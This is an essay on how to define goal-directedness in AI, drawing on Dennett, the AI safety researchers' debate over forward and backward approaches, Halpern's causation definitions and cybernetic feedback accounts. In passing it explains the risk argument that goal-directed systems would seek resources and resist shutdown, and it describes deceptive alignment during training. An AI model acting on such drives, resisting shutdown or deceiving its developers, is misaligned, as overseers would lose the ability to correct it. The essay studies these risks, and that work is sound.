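# Defining goal-directedness in AI systems: how definitions and examples correct each other

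## What goal-directedness means and why a definition is wanted

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour aims at bringing something about. Most writers on the subject think goal-directedness comes in degrees. People and animals are the familiar cases, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use the word for machines as well, and it is far less clear which machines it applies to.

Almost everyone would say that a chess program has a goal and a falling stone does not, but people disagree about a thermostat. The program picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and when its opponent blocks one attack it finds another. The stone reaches the ground at least as reliably as the program wins its games, but it stops on any ledge in its path, and nobody learns anything by supposing that it is trying to reach the ground. The thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when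 the room is warm. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and the temperature stays near the setting, which looks a good deal like aiming. Yet the mechanism may be little more than a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit.

AI researchers care about such questions because of an argument about risk. If a very capable system pursues almost any goal, more money, computing power or influence would help it succeed, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then probably fail. These behaviours follow from the goal and the ability to see what serves it, so nobody has to build in greed or a fear of death. But the whole argument assumes that the system pursues a goal, and capability (what a system can do when it tries) doesn't guarantee that. Chess programs have long played better than any person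 without ever resisting being switched off. One may reply that they do have a goal, but one limited to the game. In that case the argument depends on which kinds of goal a system has, and a definition would have to distinguish those kinds.

A definition would also help people who hope to avoid the danger by building useful systems that are less goal-directed, such as systems that attend only to a human supervisor's short-term wishes. Without one, it is hard to tell whether such a design is actually less goal-directed.

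### Policies, utility functions and two kinds of definition

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including situations that never arise. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. A simple thermostat's policy is to close the switch below 20 degrees and open it otherwise. A chess program's policy assigns a move to every legal position, though there are far too many positions to write out. A policy doesn't describe how the system arrives at its action, so two programs may have the same policy but compute their moves differently.

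A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a win in chess is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A sharp attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A quiet move that wins three times in ten and otherwise draws has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so a program that maximises expected utility plays the quiet move. But every behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits a system does little by itself to show that the system has a goal. This is a problem for defining goals as utility functions and the pursuit of a goal as maximising expected utility.

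A behavioural definition is based only on what a system does, or would do, in various circumstances, which is in effect its policy. An internal definition concerns how the behaviour comes about. On a typical internal definition, a system is goal-directed if it represents a way the world could be, compares a range of plans for getting there, and acts on the plan it rates most effective. Stricter versions also require the system to understand itself as part of the world, or to take account of effects that are distant in space and time.

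A thermostat is goal-directed under some behavioural definitions because it keeps the room at a set temperature, but not under internal definitions that require a system to compare plans. Anyone can apply a behavioural definition without looking inside the system, but they can observe only a few of the situations its policy covers, so a system that behaves differently after testing could mislead them. An internal definition might give warning of that if somebody knew what a "plan" or a "representation of an outcome" looks like inside a trained network, but nobody has a general method for finding them. A very strict internal definition also risks excluding people, since nobody has found a single goal in the human brain from which a person's choices follow.

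### Dennett's three stances

The best-known behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined someone playing against a chess computer and described three strategies, which he called stances, that the person could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, one predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could trace the electrical inputs through to the printed reply. In practice there are far too many variables, so people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, one assumes that each part does its job and works through the program's instructions. This is much easier and fails only if something malfunctions. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent,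 asks what goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and information it has, and predicts that it will make the most reasonable move. In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like a clever person.

In that paper Dennett left open whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since the prediction is the same whatever we call them. Ten years later, in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. Applied to goals, the claim is that a system has a goal if and only if treating it as rationally pursuing that goal is a good way to predict its behaviour.

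This definition is behavioural, but Dennett thought it still puts some constraints on a system's inner structure. He considered the thermostat about the most minimal case worth discussing. One can credit it with a belief that the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, connected differently, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its "belief" is about heat. Suppose the thermostat could also see whether occupants were shivering, had some information about geography, and had to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would make its inner structure more complex and the device harder to use for another job. Eventually it would work in only one kind of surroundings, and Dennett held that it would then have beliefs about heat and about this very room. There is no sharp line between the simple thermostat and the complex one, which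 fits a property that comes in degrees.

The intentional stance leaves a gap in the argument about risk. When people have successfully predicted a system's behavior by treating it as pursuing a goal, they have done so only in the situations they observed. The argument concerns situations nobody has seen, including ones where pursuing the goal would be catastrophic. Expecting the pattern to hold there requires further justification, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism or of how training shapes systems of that type.

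### How a counterexample works

A counterexample is a case that a definition misclassifies. The definition is too wide if it includes a system that has no goal, and too narrow if it excludes a system that has one.

Dennett gave a counterexample of the first sort to a loose version of his own view, on which a system has goals whenever ascribing beliefs and desires to it correctly predicts its behaviour. A lectern meets this definition. If we ascribe to it the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there above all else, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Everything else would qualify in the same way, so the definition fails to distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't.

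Dennett revised the definition to require more than correct predictions. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its "beliefs" to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions we couldn't make otherwise. The revised definition is therefore comparative, since it requires the stance to add predictive power.

Dennett considered an objection to this repair from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians with a perfect grasp of physics could predict every movement on Wall Street, particle by particle, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. If the definition depends on what an observer needs, human beings would have no beliefs or goals from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by indefinitely many different movements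 of finger and vocal cord, with the same effect on the market, and an observer who tracks only the movements does not see what they have in common. He said that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. This is a fair answer to the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it leaves open how much better than its rivals the intentional prediction has to be, and how to measure the difference.

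Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, offered a different way to tighten the definition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which he called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers only those episodes. In each of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, so ascribing the desire brings out a unity that the mechanical account misses. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one mechanism accounts for every occasion on which it closes the switch, but Dennett was content to include it as a very poor specimen. A case that people judge so differently is a weak counterexample, because someone defending a definition can always accept what it implies about the case instead of changing it.

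Defining a system as having a goal when it reliably brings about some particular outcome is too narrow. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program loses every game, so by this definition the beginner does not have the goal of winning. That is plainly false. Someone who assumes that the beginner wants to win will predict the moves better than someone who does not, and will expect the beginner to grab an undefended queen, for example. The mistake is to equate having a goal with being able to reach it. The natural repair is to ask whether the actions make sense given what the player believes, and to attribute the defeats to poor beliefs about the position. The definition is also too wide, because a falling stone reliably reaches the ground and would therefore count as having a goal.

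### Five tests from the literature

Each case usually exposes only one fault in a definition. Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed what AI researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goal-directedness, and tried to turn the intuitions behind many such cases into five tests for any proposed definition.

A definition must first restrict the space of goals. If every utility function counts as a goal, every system has one, so a definition must either admit fewer utility functions or describe goals in some other way, perhaps in terms of the concepts that the system itself uses. A common suggestion is to restrict goals by simplicity. The restriction should allow human well-being as a possible goal but exclude "choose actions whose names begin with the letter A". The letter-A example is also a problem for definitions based on a system's internal workings, since a program could search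 thoroughly through its options for one that begins with A.

A definition should also provide a way to explain a system by its goals. The more goal-directed the system is, the more this explanation should improve on a purely mechanical one, in accuracy or simplicity. This turns Dennett's idea into a requirement, and it needs a precise measure because people ascribe minds so easily. In the 1960s, users very quickly became emotionally attached to ELIZA, a simple program that picked out keywords and turned their remarks into questions. Their attachment alarmed its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum.

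One test of goal-directedness is generalization: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its surroundings change. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for more than fifty years between habits, which are quick and take little thought but are inflexible, and goal-directed behaviour, which takes more thought and adjusts to new circumstances. A thermostat can adjust to an open window, but if it were wired to an air conditioner instead of the boiler, it would keep chilling a room that was already cold.

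Under the far-sightedness test, the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be. This test has the narrowest support. Writers on AI risk tend to require it because a system that looks only a moment ahead has little reason to gather resources or guard against being switched off. Psychologists and Dennett don't give it special importance, and a mouse that runs for the nearest cheese is pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Far-sightedness may be better understood as part of what would make a goal dangerous.

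The last test concerns competence, which Shimi, Campolo and Collman divide into two parts. The first is how far a system can get towards its goal across a range of conditions. This should matter only up to a minimum. A behavioural definition can't be applied to a system too incompetent to show any sign of its goal, but above that minimum a weak chess player is as goal-directed as a champion. The second part is how efficiently the system moves towards its goal, which should rise with goal-directedness. This is open to doubt because of a proposed design called a quantilizer, which ranks actions by a utility function and then picks at random from the top few per cent, weighted by some base distribution, instead of always taking the best. It is meant to achieve the goal while avoiding the side effects of all-out optimisation. If it works, a system can be less efficient and still reach its goal,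 and it is not obvious that this makes it less goal-directed.

Dennett's account does fairly well on explanation and generalization, but it barely specifies what a goal is and gives no formula for "better predicted". Most later formal definitions are attempts to fill one of those gaps. Shimi, Campolo and Collman put forward the five tests so that anyone proposing a definition would have to discuss them. They did not claim that all five state truths about goal-directedness, and they did not necessarily share the intuitions behind them. They allowed that a good definition might contradict one intuition if the others solidly supported it. People disagree about how much authority such intuitions should have and whether to start from them at all.

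## Whether the definition or the examples should come first

Shimi, Campolo and Collman published their five tests in January 2021, and other AI researchers objected almost at once to how they had arrived at them. Adam Shimi defended the method, while Daniel Kokotajlo, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo each had their own view of how to proceed. All four wanted a definition so they could find out whether the arguments about AI risk hold up, but they disagreed about where to start and what should make someone give up a definition.

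### Intuitions or risk arguments

Shimi wanted to start with a formal definition, test it against intuitions about familiar cases, and only then ask whether the arguments about risk hold for the systems that satisfy it. He called this the forward approach. In the backward approach, a researcher starts with the arguments and works out which property they rely on.

Shimi had tried the backward approach on Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early source for the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Omohundro argues, for instance, that such systems will try to improve themselves. Shimi looked for the feature of goal-directedness behind this argument and found only that a goal-directed system does things that make it better at reaching its goal, which is already most of what people mean by "goal-directed". He concluded that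 the arguments depend entirely on the intuitive notion, so one might as well study that notion directly.

I think a simple example shows that this was too quick.

A satnav searches through routes and picks the fastest, and it seems fair to describe it as trying to get the driver there quickly. But it will never rewrite its own software to search better, because its only options are routes. Omohundro's argument therefore assumes more than the intuitive notion of goal-directedness does. The system's options must include changes to itself, and it must be able to tell that those changes would help. We find these extra conditions by applying the argument to a particular system.

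Kokotajlo preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about risk correct. If there is no such definition, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. He worried that Shimi's test against intuitions would lead people to reject a definition that does everything the risk arguments require, just because it classifies some unrelated case oddly. He was happy to let intuitions guide the search, but he didn't want to require that a definition match them.

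Shah took a similar view. He thought the five tests might be useful as a research strategy, but he would choose the definition that makes the risk argument work best. He doubted that we could learn much about risk from a definition based on how well goals explain behaviour.

Shimi replied that it looks extremely hard to prove that no concept could make the arguments work. He would rather formalise the cluster of ideas people seem to have in mind and see whether the arguments work for that. If they don't, he would take this as strong evidence against the arguments in general, though he admitted this was a bet. Kokotajlo answered that it would be better evidence, or at least a different kind of evidence, if somebody tried hard to find a concept that rescues the arguments and failed. He seems right. If an argument fails for the concept its authors had in mind, they made a mistake, but someone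 may still be able to repair the argument.

But Kokotajlo's standard has its own problem. The risk argument's two premises are that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed and that goal-directed systems will tend to seek power and resist shutdown. If we define a goal-directed system as one that seeks power and resists shutdown, the second premise is true by definition, but we lose our reasons for believing the first. If we instead count every system whose behaviour fits some utility function as goal-directed, the first premise is trivially true, but the second is false. A definition is useful here only if there are independent reasons to believe both premises.

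Many of the reasons people give for the first premise concern goals in the ordinary sense. For example, humans have goals, and companies will want systems that can work out how to achieve a given objective. If a purpose-built definition differs too much from the ordinary concept, these reasons may no longer support the premise. So intuitions matter even to someone who cares only about risk, although intuitions about the systems companies are likely to build matter more than intuitions about thermostats.

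Kokotajlo also offered a definition, which he described as the obvious or naive one. In his definition, the paradigmatic goal-directed system represents an outcome and follows the plan it rates most effective, as the typical internal definition requires. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to the paradigmatic one.

Shimi thought this sounded like Dennett's intentional stance, with an ideally rational agent as the paradigm. Kokotajlo accepted the resemblance but pointed out that Dennett commits to one kind of similarity: treating the system like the paradigm predicts its behaviour well. That rules out caring about internal structure. Kokotajlo liked the word "relevantly" because it makes people say why they are asking. But until someone says which similarities are relevant, no counterexample can refute the definition, because its defender can always reply that the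 case is, or isn't, similar in the right way.

### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo doubted that there is a single property to find. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy, and he saw no reason to expect one of agency, a term he uses interchangeably with goal-directedness. He proposed treating it as a loose cluster of traits, working out which traits are useful to include and how they interact, and then analysing each trait in the same way. His *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) lists six:

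- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
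- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, instead of repeating the same behaviour.

Each of these comes in degrees, so two systems may be impossible to rank. A satnav compares routes by their outcomes and finds a new one when a road closes, but it has no conception of itself. A person has a rich conception of herself but may spend the morning undoing what she did the night before. The list has no rule for weighing her self-awareness against her incoherence, so we can't use it to decide which is more goal-directed overall.

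This isn't a serious fault for Ngo, who wants to know which traits make a system dangerous. A system that doesn't understand that it is part of the world can't recognise its own shutdown as an obstacle. Scale matters for the same reason as far-sightedness. Someone who began with intuitions about simple animals and machines might not have thought to include self-awareness or scale. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found no other author who made self-awareness a condition of goal-directedness. They also complained that Ngo's list is less useful than Dennett's account for predicting what a system will do.

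Ngo considered his own approach a backward one. He starts from the claim that people could build dangerous systems with something like agency, and asks what kinds of thinking those systems would have in common, such as making long-term plans. The next step is to pick out traits that add a lot to the danger but little to usefulness, and the last is to design training that prevents those traits from arising. Shimi thought researchers were still stuck on picking out the traits.

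### Why training might matter to a definition

Ngo wanted definitions that let us predict how a system will behave from how its developers trained it, before anyone has observed it. He thought this more important than predicting an existing system's future behaviour from its past behaviour, and gave three reasons.

One reason was that no artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work, existed to study. Anyone asking how likely AGIs are to be goal-directed therefore has to ask how the trait might emerge. This reason is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2021. People dispute whether any current system deserves the name AGI, but language-model agents now write software, operate other programs and work on some tasks for hours. Researchers can test definitions on these systems and watch goal-directed behaviour develop. *Goal-Directedness is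 in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly recommends studying how such behaviour emerges in simulation and not relying solely on humanlike explanations of it. Part of Ngo's point still holds, because future systems may differ from current ones. A definition that fits the agents of 2026 could fail for their successors, and understanding how training produces the trait might help us predict when that will happen.

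Another reason was deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves as its developers wish during training because this will later serve its own goals. If that can happen, observed behaviour isn't enough to establish the system's goals. Shimi agreed, but said that he had never meant to limit himself to observed behaviour. A definition could cover what the system would do in every situation, and researchers might check it by examining the system's internal workings or by formally verifying its program. This answers Ngo in principle, but there is no general method for reading goals out of a trained network.

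Ngo's remaining reason was about what to do after a failure. If developers find that they have built a dangerously goal-directed system, they need to know why the goal-directedness arose so that they can change the training. They can't learn this from a definition that only lets them recognise goal-directedness. Shimi accepted this too, but he thought that studying how goal-directedness arises first requires a definition that can be checked.

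The history of medicine gives some support to both of them. Physicians had a working definition of scurvy, based on its symptoms, long before anyone knew about vitamin C. They could hardly have looked for the cause of a disease they couldn't identify, which is Shimi's point. But once they had studied cases and learned the cause, they made it part of the definition, and could then separate scurvy from other conditions with bleeding gums.

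Ngo recommended roughly this procedure. He thought that defining the property first and defining it through training were both incomplete, and that researchers have to interweave them by starting with a tentative definition, identifying examples and counterexamples, adjusting the definition, and repeating. He added that the examples should be systems people could actually build, which would exclude thought experiments such as Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

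### How the positions moved

Ngo also challenged the distinction between forward and backward approaches by asking which intuitions the forward approach should use. Intuitions about humans alone will probably miss important features of very capable machines. If the intuitions are about superintelligent machines, the approach hardly differs from starting with the risk arguments. Shimi conceded that the distinction had come to seem increasingly doubtful and gave it up. He still believed in a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers should find first and then adapt to questions about AI. But he had also told Kokotajlo that he would accept a definition that violated some intuitions if it worked for the risk arguments, so their positions differed little.

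Later in 2021, Shimi retracted more of his earlier position, writing in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* that he had been wrong to reject the backward approach. He thanked another researcher, John Wentworth, for pressing him to start from applications. He said that ignoring them had led him into tangents whose relevance he couldn't check, and had made him miss several lines of research. He then examined what each of four applications would require of a definition.

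The first was convergent subgoals, meaning intermediate aims such as self-preservation that would serve almost any final goal. Shimi proposed that high goal-directedness should be necessary but not sufficient for having them. He suggested working out the necessary condition by listing systems with and without each subgoal and looking for what they have in common.

He also wanted the concept to replace optimal policies, which researchers often use as a stand-in for systems with goals. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, doesn't play perfectly, and people have probably never built an optimal policy for any task too large to enumerate. Perfect play may depend on subtle tricks that a competent system would never find. A definition should therefore cover the competent systems that people build, and mediocre ones such as an average chess player, but still exclude some policies.

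A third application came from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce a program that searches internally for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one its developers intended. Shimi expected some systems to pose the same danger without such a search. He wanted a definition under which the paper's arguments would apply to every goal-directed system. Finally, he wanted the definition to explain why approval-directed systems, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of, seem less goal-directed than systems that simply maximise something. He shared that intuition but hadn't found a convincing way to spell it out.

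These requirements do narrow the definition down, but they can conflict. The first requires the definition to include every system with convergent subgoals, and the third requires it to exclude any system to which the arguments about learned optimisation don't apply. A hand-written planner that guards against shutdown has a convergent subgoal, so the first requirement includes it. The third excludes it, because the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* are about what training produces, and this planner wasn't trained. The obvious fix is to restrict the third requirement to trained systems. It takes an example to notice the problem, and much of Shimi's new programme consisted of listing examples, so in practice he had moved a long way towards Ngo's position.

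Morgan Rogers then took up the subject under Shimi's supervision, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs*, he wrote that he planned to test the concept itself rather than only compare existing definitions. He would ask how it applies in extreme cases and whether the intuitions behind it are consistent. His starting view was close to the explanation test, with simplicity as the measure.

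Rogers saw a difficulty with this from the start. How simple an explanation is depends on what the observer knows. An agent might collect some of a set of apparently identical objects and leave the rest, seemingly at random. If we then learn that the objects it collects share a hidden property, a goal explains everything it does. Rogers hoped for a quantitative definition, not a yes-or-no one, that wouldn't change much when the available information changed slightly. The project continued at least until July 2022, with a long essay, *Goal-directedness: tackling complexity*. In 2024, other researchers published maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of the comparative kind he wanted.

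### Explication, reflective equilibrium and conceptual engineering

Philosophers had argued about the same choices for decades. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the animals it covers have far more in common and more general laws apply to them.

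Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. He was willing to give up a good deal of similarity for fruitfulness. He also thought one should clarify the everyday concept informally, with examples, before proposing a replacement. Shimi's original plan was close to explication, except that it put the test of similarity before the test of usefulness. Carnap would probably have agreed with Kokotajlo about a definition that fails the similarity test but passes the usefulness test.

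P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept doesn't solve problems about the original. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. The same objection applies to a definition of goal-directedness designed to make the risk arguments valid. If the evidence that AI systems will have goals is about goals in the ordinary sense, it may not show that they will have goals in the newly defined sense.

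Nelson Goodman described a different procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls later applied this to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, similarly compared intuitions to experimental data, which a theory should mostly fit in simple and obvious cases. Ngo's cycle of definition, counterexample and adjustment also works this way. The main difficulty is that people who start with different judgements may reach different equilibria. Someone who is sure that a thermostat has no goal and someone who is willing to call it a very simple agent could both end up with consistent definitions.

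Conceptual engineering is the more recent name for asking which concept we should have, given what we want it for. In a well-known example, Sally Haslanger asks which concepts of race and gender would be most useful in fighting injustice. Ngo mentioned conceptual engineering in support of his approach, and Kokotajlo and Shah were in effect doing it too. It also helps when two equilibria conflict, because one can ask which serves the purpose better. But people have to agree on the purpose, and someone studying animal behaviour wants something different from a definition of goal-directedness than someone worried about AI does.

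### Halpern's definitions of causation

To defend his view that one should find a core concept and then adapt it, Shimi pointed to Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood had praised Halpern for working through the traditional puzzle cases, as philosophers do, and then adjusting his formal definitions to suit a particular problem. Halpern's work on causation is probably the best record of what happens when someone revises a formal definition against examples for many years.

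Actual causation concerns whether one particular event caused another, as opposed to whether, say, smoking causes cancer in general. Under the simplest proposal, the but-for test, an event is a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it obviously broke the bottle.

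*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) proposed a definition of causality based on structural equations, which state how the value of each variable depends on others. Halpern and Pearl supported the definition by showing that it handles examples that had caused trouble for other definitions. They later updated it, and Halpern (2015) changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. He argued that the new version was simpler, took less computation to apply, gave the same answers as the earlier versions on the standard examples, and handled problem cases that Hopkins and Pearl had raised.

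In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X really does have the value x, and the outcome really does occur.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change X, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of X would do the same job.

For the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit, and BS be 1 if the bottle smashes. The equations are:

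SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

In fact Suzy's rock hits and Billy's doesn't, so BH = 0. If we hold BH at 0 and Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and holding other variables at their actual values can't change that, so his throw is not a cause. Both results match what nearly everyone would say.

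A harder case is a forest fire started by a camper's dropped match, where the definition counts the oxygen in the air as a cause as much as the match. Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour's 2018 review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality* traces his attempts to fix this by adding a condition about what is normal. At first he required the imagined situation to be at least as normal as the real one. This rules out oxygen as a cause, because a world without it is much less normal than ours. But it also rules out a gardener's routine watering as a cause of her plants' survival, because a world where she neglects them is less normal than the real one.

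Halpern responded with graded causation, which compares the candidate causes and selects the one whose imagined situation is most normal. Under this account, the gardener is the cause again. But as Rosenberg and Glymour pointed out, it gives the wrong answer about Suzy. The test of her throw relies on a situation in which Billy throws and misses, and the story says that he is accurate. A world in which neither child throws is more normal, so under the revised account the cause is the two throws together. Halpern's earlier condition had the same problem, and he had replied that Billy's missing wasn't so abnormal after all. Rosenberg and Glymour thought he said this only because he needed it to be true.

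Revising a definition of goal-directedness to handle a new counterexample can make it fail on a case it used to get right, so one has to recheck every earlier case after each revision.

### The stone soup objection

Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues had already argued in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010) that philosophers' usual method wouldn't find a correct account of actual causation, though they allowed that there might be one. Philosophers were generalising from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, nearly all with very few variables, and cases with more variables produce new puzzles. The essay also questioned whether philosophers' judgements about these cases have any authority, and noted that psychologists had done little to find out whether other people share them.

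The objection is strong because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of factors. If two factors, each present or absent, determine whether an outcome occurs, 16 possible rules could connect them to the outcome. With three factors there are 256 rules, with four 65,536, and with five more than four billion. Thirty famous examples are a very small and unrepresentative test of a definition, even if it gets them all right.

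Rosenberg and Glymour found a case with only three variables that illustrates this. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in killing someone, and they all shoot at once. Any one of the shots would have been enough to kill the victim. On Halpern's 2015 definition, the leader is a cause of the death, because if he hadn't acted, the gang wouldn't have either, and the victim would have lived. The gang members are not causes, because the leader's shot would have killed the victim even if they hadn't fired. They are not even parts of a cause, because the leader satisfies the definition alone, and the third condition then rules out a larger cause that includes both him and them. Rosenberg and Glymour called this result morally intolerable. They also said that the pattern seemed never to have come up in a literature full of ingenious examples.

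But Halpern's answer looks right when the same equations describe a machine. If one component sticks and makes a second one stick, and either alone would cause the fault, an engineer should replace the first. Halpern accepts this result. Which verdict seems correct therefore depends on whether we want to repair a machine or hold people responsible, and one formula may not suit both purposes.

One response to the objection is to accept it and give the definition some other support. Sander Beckers, in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), agreed that fitting definitions to examples isn't enough on its own, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. He started from a general idea behind Pearl's early work, that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He derived twelve definitions from different ways of making "necessary" and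 "sufficient" precise, and only then used examples to choose among them. The examples don't have to support a definition by themselves, because the general idea already gives some reason to believe each candidate.

Halpern's practice also has some merit. Holding some variables at their actual values is useful for more than getting Suzy's case right, though *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) grants that it seems ad hoc at first. It lets one measure how a factor affects an outcome along one path while ignoring its effects along another, and it extends to settings without structural equations. These uses are some evidence of what Carnap called fruitfulness, which a repair made only to fit one story would be unlikely to have. They don't show that the definition is correct in cases nobody has examined.

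According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers still have no universal mathematical definition of actual causation, and some now argue for having several. Many of the proposed definitions keep Halpern's first and third conditions and change only the second. Researchers have spent a long time on that one condition, which should lower hopes of quickly defining goal-directedness in the same way.

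The stone soup objection applies to goal-directedness at least as strongly. In a toy world with ten situations and four actions available in each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that pick one action per situation, and people have intuitions about very few of them. Ngo's preference for buildable systems removes some cases, but every policy in that toy world is easy to build. The objection does little to weaken counterexamples, because a single clear case can refute a definition that claims to cover everything, however many cases remain unexamined. Supporting a definition is much harder. Ideally, researchers would have many systems whose goals they know from something other than intuition, and they can at least approximate this by training systems on objectives they choose.

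## Missiles, marbles and a hawk as tests of feedback definitions

People were proposing definitions of goal-directedness and finding counterexamples to them before Halpern's work on causation. During the Second World War, engineers began to build weapons that turned when their target turned, much as a falcon follows a pigeon, though nobody supposed that the weapons wanted anything.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that such machines and animals have negative feedback in common. A homing missile, which became the standard example, detects how far off course it is, steers to reduce the error, and then detects the new error. Part of its output comes back as input, and the feedback is negative because the returning signal acts to reduce the error instead of increasing it.

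Suppose a missile corrects a fixed multiple k of its error at each step, so that an error of e becomes (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, an error of 8 metres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If the target swerves, the error grows and so does the correction. But if k is 2.5, an error of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the missile swings more and more widely from side to side. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew about machines that overshoot in this way. The overcorrecting missile has the same kind of mechanism as the accurate one and presumably the same goal, but it will never hit its target. It therefore counts as goal-directed under a definition based on mechanism but not under one based on success.

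Rosenblueth and Wiener also thought that a machine's purpose belongs to the machine and doesn't depend on what its designer had in mind. In 1950, they pointed out that a weapon might reliably hunt down people its designer never meant to harm.

### Nagel's definition

Over the next two decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define the kind of behaviour that feedback makes possible, using the ideas of plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise stop it from reaching that end.

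Nagel gave the most careful version of the feedback definition in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and the philosopher Matthew Tugby reconstructs it in *Teleology* (2024). Take a system S in some state G, with parts A, B and C whose conditions can vary. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" towards G if, whenever a primary variation occurs within some range, the other parts change in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back. The definition can also include variation that comes from the surroundings.

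Nagel's favourite example was human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water. Drinking a litre of water would by itself dilute the blood, but the kidneys respond by passing more water. The definition never uses the word "goal" or anything like it, since G is just a state and the rest is cause and effect. Nagel intended this, because if the definition works, biologists can talk about goals without supposing that the future influences the present or that kidneys have intentions. The definition also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because some systems can compensate for a wider range of variations than others.

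### The marble in the bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl meets these conditions. It rolls back if you push it up any side, and it still ends up at the bottom if you knock it sideways on the way down. A pendulum in a gust of wind also returns to its lowest point. Few people would say either has a goal, so the marble casts doubt on the claim that plasticity and persistence are sufficient for goal-directedness.

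One response is to accept that the marble counts as goal-directed. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the marble may have very little of it, because it recovers from a push but not from being lifted out of the bowl. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted a magnetic compass as goal-directed, and Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have more recently defended views of this sort. The drawback is that everything that settles into an equilibrium, including a cooling cup of tea, then has a trace of goal-directedness.

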